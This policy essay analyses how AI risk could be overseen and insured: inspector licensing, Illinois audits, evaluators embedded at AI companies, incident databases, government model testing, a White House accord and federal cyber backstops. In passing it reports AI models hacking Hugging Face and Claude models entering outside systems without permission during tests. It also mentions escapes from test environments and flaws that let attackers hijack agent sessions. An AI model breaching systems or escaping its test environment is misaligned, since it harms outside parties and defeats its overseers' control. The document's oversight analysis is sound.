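Official approval of inspectors also did not prevent the French breast implant scandal. The manufacturer PIP filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a private firm officially approved to certify medical devices, certified PIP's quality controls. The inspectors announced their visits, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. The European Commission later told inspectors to make unannounced visits as well.

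Neither state bill bars IVO staff from owning shares in, or working for, the companies they inspect, although CSIS says that both do. Ohio's ban on owning shares in AI companies covers members of a state advisory council, and the attorney general would write the conflict rules for inspectors later. Connecticut asks applicants to describe their own policies. California expressly lets inspectors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result.

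Ohio's rule against misleading the inspector, which CSIS also cites, punishes dishonest developers, but a developer that tells the truth to a lenient inspector would keep the presumption.

The threat of losing a licence is more useful, but mainly against common accidents. Suppose a licence is worth $50 million to an inspector in future profits. If leniency raises the yearly chance of a disqualifying accident from 1% to 5%, it costs the inspector an average of $2 million a year. If leniency instead raises the yearly chance of a disqualifying catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000, the average cost is only $20,000 a year, and an inspector could easily earn more than that by being lenient.

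The best point in CSIS's reply is that insurers would still have their own money at stake. Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products, as Trout and colleagues recount. Insurers that relied on its label lost money when a bad product caused a fire, so they wanted strict tests even though manufacturers paid for them. But a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. In the example above, the presumption lowers the claims from $20 million to $5 million whether or not the inspector is any good, so the insurer has less reason to check.

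There is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when a regulator assigns, pays and checks them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors used to report many readings just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator at 473 plants. At about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

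A legislature could adopt the same rules for AI and pay the inspectors through a levy on developers. Connecticut, Ohio and California instead let the developer choose the inspector. Random assignment would be harder in AI, since few people can assess a frontier model and some of them used to work for the developers, but a regulator could at least assign the inspector from a short list.

Fathom's role is another reason to read the case for IVOs carefully. Fathom paid for the CSIS report. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill, and CSIS says Connecticut's sponsor based his bill on Fathom's framework. The report's author and a Fathom representative both testified for Ohio's bill. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from one organisation and people close to it, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

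### Illinois's audits

Illinois, by contrast, requires audits without licensing the auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the law, signed that month, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. CSIS says New York also requires audits, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's account.

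CSIS criticises the Illinois law because it does not license auditors, set standards for their independence or give their findings any legal effect. CSIS also warns that developers may pick friendly reviewers and simply file the paperwork. The criticism is fair, but the law has two advantages over the Ohio bill. Passing an audit does not protect a developer from lawsuits, so a lenient audit does not weaken its existing reasons to be careful. Every large developer also has to take part, including those that would never volunteer.

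### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have given outside evaluators access without being legally required to. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

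OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see what a yearly audit would miss, such as a test that staff dropped because the results were awkward. They can also watch models the company uses internally but has not released. Their work is closer to what INPO's teams do than to checking a finished product, and this kind of inspection might have exposed Takata's false data.

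Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station at large banks. The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear plant. But these examiners and inspectors work for the government, and a bank or plant owner cannot send them away. METR has no legal right to stay at Anthropic. The publication rules matter so much because an evaluator without legal powers depends on publicity to make a company act. Redacting a trade secret does little harm, but delaying publication by a few weeks could mean that a warning appears after the model is already in use.

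## What do joint testing and information sharing add?

An evaluator such as METR can study an AI model inside the company that built it, but it lacks the federal government's secret intelligence about who might misuse the model and legal power to order the company to stop. For example, most people who can tell a dangerous answer about nuclear weapons from a harmless one work for the government and cannot publish what they know. So Anthropic spent about a year working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, on a filter that blocks worrying conversations with its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025).

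AI companies have the systems and the records of what goes wrong with them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody at OpenAI intended it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Hugging Face could study the break-in from its own records, but those would not show what OpenAI's staff knew or when.

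Joint testing and information sharing combine these two kinds of knowledge. Neither pays for losses, so their value depends on whether they prevent disasters.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place, but only that airline heard about it.

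The FAA, the aviation regulator, started collecting reports of such near misses in 1975, but many pilots did not trust it because it could also suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a report, with her name and telephone number on a separate strip. Analysts with experience in aviation read the report and may call her with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to her. They also remove names and other identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database.

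The stamped strip protects her if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she filed within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. It also cannot use her report as evidence against her. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with names attached.

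Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year with NASA, according to CSIS. When NASA's analysts notice a hazard in the reports, such as a confusing chart or a badly lit runway, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Flying on US airlines has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so it is hard to say how much the reports contributed.

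Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that in roughly the previous three years, helicopters and commercial planes there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. Voluntary reports had described such encounters for more than a decade. The FAA closed the helicopter route only after the crash.

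### Sharing warnings about cyberattacks

Many industries, including banking, electricity and health care, have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which passes warnings about cyberattacks between its members. If a bank finds malicious software on its network, it can send the centre technical details, such as the internet addresses the software contacts. The centre can pass these on without naming the bank, and other banks can block the addresses within hours. This is much faster than aviation's system, but the other banks may not learn from the warning why the first bank was vulnerable.

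A company's lawyers may object to sharing even this much, but the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed most of their objections. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing threat data under its rules and lets competitors exchange the data without breaking antitrust law. Agencies cannot release the data under freedom-of-information law or use it to penalise the company that sent it. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

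These protections have become unreliable. Congress let the act expire at the end of September 2025, revived it in November, and later extended it only to September 30, 2026. Data that companies share after that date has the same protection only if Congress has renewed the act again. Short extensions are a poor basis for a new sharing centre, which may take years to win its members' trust. Trout and colleagues want Congress to reauthorise the act for the long term so that the AI industry can have its own centre.

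The government is also trying to coordinate the search for software flaws, which AI has made much faster. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. The clearinghouse is meant to keep companies from duplicating each other's searches, confirm the flaws they find, and help decide which to repair first. Companies choose whether to take part.

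### An incident database for AI

CSIS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to run an AI incident database with two reporting tracks. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, in exchange for confidentiality and some legal protection. They would have to report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. CSIS thinks the voluntary track needs no new law but the compulsory one probably does.

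Support for collecting this data is unusually broad. Trout and colleagues propose a similar division between voluntary and compulsory reports. CSIS notes that Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want regulators to require standardised reports. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Copying aviation's bargain would be harder than CSIS suggests. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it is the agency that would punish them. NIST does not punish AI companies, so it cannot make the same offer. Companies mostly fear lawsuits from victims and action by state attorneys general, and NIST cannot prevent either without new legislation. Removing names may not conceal the developer's identity either. Few companies supply the models that most AI products use, so a detailed account of an unusual failure could easily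 reveal which one was involved.

CSIS also expects the database to help insurers estimate how often losses happen, but voluntary reports are badly suited to this. NASA warns researchers that they cannot use the reports it collects to measure how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report.

Suppose companies voluntarily report 1,000 cases to NIST of AI agents paying fraudulent invoices, at an average cost of $20,000 each. If those are half of all cases, there were 2,000, and an insurer covering all 10,000 companies that use these agents would need about $4,000 from each to cover the losses. If they are only 1%, there were 100,000, and the insurer would need $200,000 from each. The reports would still help insurers design tests by showing how agents get fooled. To set prices, though, insurers need compulsory reports, a clear definition of an incident, and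 a count of the systems in use.

CSIS argues that companies can share AI incidents more freely than software flaws, since news that a model invented a medical code does not help attackers. That is true of most routine errors, but less so of the incidents that matter most for catastrophic risk. A full account of how a model broke out of its test environment, or how someone got past its safeguards, could help others do the same. The compulsory track would therefore need a secure part that the public and most insurers could not read.

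Secrecy also hurts victims. Under the CSIS proposal, Congress could shield the compulsory reports from discovery, the process that lets people who sue a company demand its documents. Congress could protect the report itself but leave the underlying records open to the courts, so that reporting an incident would not keep the evidence from victims.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and wants the government to be able to investigate serious incidents as well. The Hugging Face hack supports this argument because OpenAI wrote the public account of its own delay.

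### Government testing of AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models together with their developers. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after public release. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that the government would study the models' abilities and risks and suggest improvements. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models by June 2026.

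OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI's testing had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a known method of manipulating AI agents could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A company may cooperate more readily with an inspector that has no power to punish it than with a regulator.

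CAISI can also test some models without an agreement, because several Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. In July 2026 it judged one such model, GLM-5.2, roughly equal to a US model released six months earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But if testers find a danger in a downloadable model after its release, they cannot recall every copy.

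The June order gave the NSA a larger role. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They also help the government choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen their defences. Because the trusted partners come first, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days, though some accounts describe the period as 30 days before public release.

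The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The agencies had 60 days to work out the details with developers, and the White House decided to keep the resulting framework secret. In August, De Mooy (2026) complained in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that no criteria or timelines had been published. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

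### How voluntary is the testing?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter, issued under export control law, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them. Anthropic withdrew both models. On June 26 the department made an exception for certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards. The National Law Review reported in July that Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions.

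OpenAI accepted limits without receiving such a letter. On June 26 it confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company. The restricted release lasted two weeks.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That slightly overstates the legal obligation, because no statute makes a developer hand over a model for testing, and the Commerce Department acted under export law, not the June order. But few companies would treat the next request as optional after officials took a competitor's best models off the market for 19 days.

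Regulatory pressure can make a partnership work. Reactor owners took their own institute seriously partly because they feared the federal regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, provided there are protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The letter had few such protections. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described it as "standardless" and based on disputed technical facts. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models but wants it to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has long done for exports of encryption and computer hardware. The tests could stay classified. This seems a sensible compromise, although a developer might design a model to fall just below a published threshold.

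### The White House accord

Six companies made broader promises on September 29, 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had given CAISI models to test, is not on the list.

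The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from hacking other systems. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would each check that the controls work.

The White House met the companies on December 3 and announced dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it owns.

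| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord itself is unenforceable because it creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a lenient auditor. A company that falsely told investors it had hired an auditor could be liable under ordinary securities law for the false statement, but not for skipping the audit.

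The accord's text leaves open the possibility that Congress will eventually turn the measures into law. The administration's AI task force, announced on October 4, also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the same time as the January deadlines.

### The cryptography warnings

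In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the government before the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private discussions began in the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but they had not done so.

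On December 2 the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. At least eight technology companies backed the call, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Officials had aimed to finish the change by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027.

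The companies had the discovery, and the NSA had the expertise to assess it and the authority to make others take it seriously. Together they could warn people to replace vulnerable security measures without revealing how to defeat them, which no insurance scheme could have done.

But the NSA also asked the companies to pause the research. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, VandeHei reports, and it is unclear whether every company complied. The two companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*,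 Khaleej Times, 2026).

The companies have a good argument, since two of them found weaknesses independently and a third developer with similar models could probably do the same. However, the argument does not address theft. If a company cannot protect its results, further research could let an adversary steal an attack years before the adversary would have found one alone.

The months of secrecy may also have increased the amount of data that adversaries can eventually decrypt, including medical records and government secrets that will still be sensitive in ten years. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. NIST had published its main post-quantum standards in 2024, so the government could have urged people to switch to them quickly without revealing anything new about the weaknesses. Officials may have needed some of those months to check the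 findings, but outsiders cannot judge how much time that took.

Anthropic was more open about an earlier discovery. In June 2026 it privately sent an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, to HAWK's designers. Anthropic says it later released the result and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time, which let other cryptographers check the work. Releasing it was a much easier decision because HAWK was still a proposal and few people depended on it.

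### Speed, candour and the right to leave

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The White House gave companies three months from signing the accord to hire auditors, while the audits that Illinois requires by law do not begin until 2028. But the accord was quick partly because it left out the hardest decisions, such as who may audit and what counts as passing.

Whether companies stay candid depends on what happens after they report a danger. Aviation's reporting system improved when pilots could report to an agency that could not punish them. Under the June order, by contrast, the NSA director helps to run the testing programme and decides which models it covers. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that expects a frank report to delay its product has a reason to look less hard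 for problems, or to describe them less clearly. CAISI could receive the reports and pass only the serious dangers to another agency, which would decide on restrictions. Even then, companies would need a legal duty to report severe incidents, because some will always prefer to stay quiet.

Companies can also leave joint testing. If five developers wait a month for government tests and a sixth does not, the sixth gains a month of sales, and the others have less reason to wait next time. The threat of another export order probably keeps US companies from skipping the tests, but it has much less effect on Chinese developers. In mid-2026, their models accounted for about 61% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. RANE warns that restrictions on US models could help Chinese developers.

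Finally, nobody in these partnerships has agreed to compensate victims. If criminals used one of the new cryptographic weaknesses to empty thousands of business accounts, the victims would have to turn to their banks, their insurers or the courts. A claim against the software's developer might fail if the weakness lay in mathematics that everyone had trusted for decades.

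## What has come of the proposal for a federal cyber insurance backstop?

If criminals broke a bank's encryption and emptied thousands of accounts, the federal terrorism programme would probably pay nothing, because the thieves would want money rather than political change. Since 2022, federal agencies have been studying whether catastrophic cyberattacks need a separate backstop. The government created the terrorism backstop after a disaster, so the cyber proposal is a good test of whether it can design one beforehand.

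### Four and a half years of study

In June 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, asked the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to assess jointly whether the risk to critical infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines justified a federal insurance scheme. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) did not call for a backstop, but it said that any scheme would need clear criteria for what it covers, specific security requirements and dedicated funding.

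According to *Backstopping Losses* (Banham 2023), GAO cited estimates of the loss from one severe incident that ran from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion. US insurers collected about $9.1 billion in cyber premiums in 2024, the Federal Insurance Office reports. (The $16.6 billion that Abraham and Sharkey give for the US market is closer to the world total.) The low estimate is less than four months of premiums, which insurers could manage without help, while the high one is about 110 years of premiums, so Congress cannot judge from this range whether it needs to act.

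The Treasury asked for comments in September 2022 and received 55 responses. In November 2023, Graham Steele, a senior official, announced a "tentative conclusion" that any backstop would focus on catastrophic risk (Claims Journal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2023). The article's headline goes further than the Treasury did. In a February 2024 briefing, the Federal Insurance Office (2024) said only that it was worth exploring what form a federal response should take.

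The second phase began with a conference in May 2024. According to an August briefing by the Federal Insurance Office (2024), speakers agreed that the gap in catastrophe cover was growing, but the options they discussed ranged from doing nothing to having the government handle all catastrophic cyber risk. Some favoured waiting to see how the market developed.

Little has been published since. In March 2026 the Treasury requested comments again, but only on how to change the terrorism programme so that more companies buy cover for cyberterrorism. By April it had not told GAO when it would finish the wider assessment, and in June it said it was continuing to monitor the market.

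As of early December 2026, Congress has not created a cyber backstop, and there is no sign that the joint assessment is complete. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, called the renewal of the terrorism programme a "rare window" for extending federal insurance to cyberattacks, but the bills the two chambers passed mostly continue the existing programme. The U.S. Senate's *S. 245* (2025), which a committee sent to the full chamber in June 2025, would only set up a working group on cyber insurance.

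### Why the terrorism programme covers only some cyberattacks

The terrorism insurance programme can already cover losses from a cyberattack if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as terrorism. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025) gives three reasons why certification could be difficult: the attack may not count as violent or dangerous, may have no political aim, and may do its damage abroad. An attack that erased a company's records from a server in Ireland, for example, could be hard to certify for all three reasons.

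Certification would not help every victim either. Some insurers sell cyber cover as professional liability insurance, which the programme does not cover. The Federal Insurance Office counts 11% of the cyber market outside the programme and thinks the true share is higher. As with biological attacks, the programme also pays nothing for losses that the private policy excludes.

A larger difference, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) points out, is that Congress wrote the terrorism law to reverse an exclusion. Most businesses already had property insurance in 2002, and insurers only had to add terrorism back to it. Cyber insurance is still a small market. All US cyber policies together would pay at most $1.9 trillion, compared with $159 trillion for property policies in the terrorism programme. A law that made insurers offer more cover to existing cyber customers would not help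 companies that have no cyber policy.

### NotPetya and the price of an unclear trigger

In June 2017 Russian military hackers planted malicious software, known as NotPetya, in a Ukrainian company's tax program. The software spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage. The drugmaker Merck put its losses at roughly $1.4 billion and claimed on property policies that covered "all risks". Its insurers argued that NotPetya was an act of war, which the policies excluded.

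A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action. The two sides settled on confidential terms in January 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Reading between the lines of a cyber insurance policy* (2026). That was six and a half years after the attack. If Merck could have earned 5% a year on the money, a payment that late, without interest, would have lost more than a quarter of its value. Merck could afford to wait, but a smaller company might have gone bankrupt before it was paid.

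A federal backstop modelled on the terrorism programme would also have stalled, since nobody could say what Merck's insurers owed. Such a scheme needs clear wording in the private policies as well as in the federal law.

Insurers have since tightened their policy wording, mostly by covering less. Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks since March 31, 2023. The exclusion settles who pays for an attack like NotPetya only if someone can show who launched it. The US government took eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. A group that wrote to the Treasury in 2026 warned that such delays would leave insurers and customers unsure whether the terrorism programme applied.

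### Which events should count?

The answer depends on whether the trigger is the attacker's motive, the attacker's identity or the size of the loss. The table shows how each trigger would probably work.

| Event | Terrorism programme | Backstop for state-backed attacks | Backstop for any very large cyber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware aimed at another country spreads to US companies | Doubtful | Yes, if someone can prove who sent it | Yes |
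| Criminals shut down a large cloud provider for ransom | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A foreign state sabotages the US power grid | Possibly, but not in a declared war | Yes, with the same proof | Yes |
| A faulty software update crashes computers worldwide | No | No | Only if it covers accidents |

In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of computers and cost insurers up to $1.5 billion, by one early estimate. A federal backstop limited to cyberattacks would pay nothing for a similar accident, even a much worse one.

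Lloyd's wants a narrow scheme that covers infrastructure failures and state-backed attacks, for which it says private insurers have "little to no appetite". RIMS, an association of corporate risk managers, wants one that covers every sector. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* suggests that each is acting in its own interest. Lloyd's has a central fund that supports its insurers in a catastrophe, and a broad federal scheme would compete with it. RIMS's members buy insurance and want lower premiums.

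A narrow scheme displaces little private cover because it pays mainly for what insurers already exclude. But if it covers state-backed attacks, officials have to identify the attacker before it can pay. A trigger based on the size of the losses avoids that delay, but the scheme may then pay for losses that insurers would have covered anyway.

Combining a size trigger with a high threshold looks like the best compromise. If the government paid 80% of the industry's insured cyber losses above $10 billion in a year, insurers would bear all of a $10 billion loss. Of a $100 billion loss, the government would pay $72 billion and insurers $28 billion, or about three years of US cyber premiums. This would help with a state-backed attack only if insurers removed the exclusions for such attacks from their policies, because otherwise there would be no insured loss for the government to share.

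Someone must also certify that the event has happened. The Treasury Secretary does this under the terrorism programme, but never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and Lawfare notes that RIMS complained about the resulting uncertainty. Certifying a state-backed cyberattack would be even harder, because it would amount to accusing a foreign government. A rule that triggered the backstop based only on the amount of insured losses would leave much less to the Secretary's judgement.

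### What must policyholders do in return?

Nearly everyone who supports a backstop wants companies to meet some security standard first. RIMS asked that any required controls match existing standards, such as NIST's, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Lawfare reports that companies selling security products told the government that their own kind of product should be compulsory.

NIST's cybersecurity framework is the usual candidate for a required security standard, but it does not prescribe specific actions, so an insurer could struggle to say whether a company had met it. More specific requirements can lead to disputes over claims. Insurers already ask applicants 50 or more questions about matters such as backups and login protection, and they can refuse a claim because of a wrong answer. According to independent analyses cited by Help Net Security, insurers refuse 40% to 44% of cyber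 claims. If a federal scheme added its own conditions and checked them only after an attack, many companies could find that they were not covered. Inspecting companies before their policies start would cost more but avoid some of these disputes.

Conditions on policyholders also do little to address a weakness in a shared supplier. NotPetya first infected its victims through ordinary tax software. Better backups and separated networks would have limited the damage, but only the software company could have kept the malware out of its product. A backstop could set stricter requirements for suppliers that thousands of policyholders depend on, although many of those suppliers may not be covered by it.

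### The case for acting now

Business Executives for National Security (BENS), an association of business leaders, argues that Congress should create the backstop before an attack because rescuing the economy afterwards would cost far more. BENS's *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* proposes an insurer-funded pool like Britain's Pool Re, and the industry would eventually repay any federal money. The pool would cover losses from attacks that insurers exclude as acts of war, including business that companies lose while their systems are down.

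BENS points out that Chinese government hackers have broken into US infrastructure, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations says the government would probably end up paying for a cyber catastrophe anyway.

BENS would have the Treasury declare an event as it does for terrorism, but without revealing who was responsible. The Treasury would only have to establish that a large enough attack had occurred. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with a pool meant to cover acts of war, because someone would still have to decide whether an attack qualified.

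The promise to repay taxpayers is also doubtful for the largest events. If the Treasury paid out $50 billion and recovered it through a 10% surcharge on cyber policies, repayment would take about 55 years at 2024 premiums, even without interest. A 3% surcharge on all commercial insurance in the terrorism programme would raise the money in about five years, but businesses without cyber insurance would then pay for those that had it.

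### The case for waiting

Lawfare argues that governments usually step in when a lack of insurance stops people doing business. Britain insured merchant ships in the First World War because trade would otherwise have stopped, and Congress backed terrorism insurance after developers halted construction. Nobody has shown that companies are going offline because their cyber policies exclude war. Lawfare also warns that a backstop could weaken one useful effect of scarce insurance, which is that insurers worried about one failure hitting many customers might offer discounts to those that avoid the most widely used products. It acknowledges that there is little evidence insurers do this now.

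The market has since improved for buyers. US cyber insurance prices fell for 11 quarters in a row, Help Net Security reports, and the state insurance regulators' association told the Treasury in 2026 that there was no shortage of coverage like the one after September 11. Investors have begun buying catastrophe bonds for cyber risk. In July 2026 Antares, an insurer at Lloyd's, backed a new policy against cyber war for US infrastructure operators (Recamara, 2026, *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*). A federal scheme that covered the same losses cheaply could end these private experiments.

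However, low prices for ordinary cyber cover show little about catastrophe cover, because insurers can charge less when they exclude the worst events. The reinsurer Swiss Re still holds that extreme cyber losses exceed what the private sector can carry (Hinton, *Swiss Re*, 2026). Swiss Re would gain if the government covered those losses, but its claim has some credibility because insurers seldom admit that they cannot cover a risk.

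Lawfare's test also leaves out what happens after an attack. Companies may operate normally without catastrophe cover until they need it, and then fail together. That is a reason to have a backstop ready even if its absence is not holding anyone back today, but not a reason to subsidise everyday cyber insurance. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that insurance pays for only 1% of the economic losses from cyberattacks, but a backstop for rare catastrophes would leave most of the rest uninsured.

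### RAND's data repository

The research organisation RAND proposed in June 2025 that the government collect data on cyber incidents as part of developing a backstop, according to Livesay's *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository* (2025). RAND thinks the limits of private cover justify exploring federal support. R Street Institute's *Part Two* (2022) had also recommended sharing data, along with a backstop for critical infrastructure only.

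Existing figures on cyber losses are poor. The FBI recorded $49 million of ransomware losses for 2021, while financial institutions reported $590 million of suspicious ransomware-related activity to the Treasury for the first half of that year. According to GAO, the FBI's figure excludes lost business, and some victims do not report any losses. CISA, which is supposed to help judge whether a backstop is necessary, was not collecting data on victims' costs at the time of GAO's review.

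A repository would help insurers price common attacks, but it could not show how often a $1 trillion attack happens because there has never been one. It would be more useful for catastrophes if it also recorded which companies rely on which suppliers, because officials could then estimate how far a failure at one supplier would spread. That could narrow GAO's range. The government could start collecting the data before Congress agreed on a backstop.

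### What the delay means for newer technologies

Congress passed the terrorism insurance law 14 months after September 11. The cyber assessment has taken more than three times as long and has not produced a recommendation. This fits the Council on Foreign Relations' observation that Congress tends to legislate after catastrophes.

But Congress can act before a disaster. It passed the nuclear liability law in 1957 and the space launch scheme in 1988, both before a serious commercial accident. Nuclear and launch companies could credibly say that they might not invest without protection. Companies that depend on the internet cannot credibly say that, because they have kept operating online without a backstop. AI companies are in much the same position, since they already sell their products widely without catastrophe cover. Congress may therefore feel little pressure to create a backstop for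 AI until there is a disaster.

The delay is weaker evidence about whether a cyber backstop is a good idea. No attack has yet done the kind of damage it would cover, so the government has lost nothing by waiting so far. Delay would quickly become harmful after a $100 billion attack, because Congress would have to define the event and choose who certifies it while companies were running out of cash. In 1976, a dispute over liability held up the swine flu vaccine for about three months. Officials could draft the trigger, deadlines and standard policy wording now, and Congress could decide later whether to fund the backstop.

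## What partnerships have been proposed for catastrophic AI losses?

Researchers have proposed several ways to pay for an AI disaster. The proposals differ mainly in who pays once a developer has used up its own money and insurance. Most rely on the federal government, but one would charge rival developers and another would sell the risk to investors.

### Government cover above the industry's money

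CSIS proposes a federal backstop with three layers. Companies and their insurers would bear the first part of a loss, the AI industry would share the next part through retrospective premiums, and the government would pay for losses above that. Congress would prepare the scheme now but introduce it in stages, because CSIS thinks nobody can set the layers sensibly without better data on losses. CSIS argues that if private insurers cope on their own, the backstop will pay nothing and so cost nothing. But the promise still has an average cost, which would be $250 million a year if there were a 0.5% chance each year of a $50 billion payment.

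CSIS's amounts for the lower layers aren't supported by its source. CSIS says Trout and colleagues sketched roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions for AI, but they give about $500 million and $13 billion as the layers for nuclear power. They attach no amounts to their AI diagram and note that its proportions are illustrative. The nuclear amounts depend on how much cover insurers will sell for a reactor and how many reactors there are, so they are a poor guide to how large the AI layers should be.

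The government has not promised to pay for losses from large reactors beyond the nuclear industry's own layers of coverage, although both papers describe it as doing so. A law that copied the Price-Anderson Act exactly would therefore leave Congress to decide after an AI disaster whether to pay.

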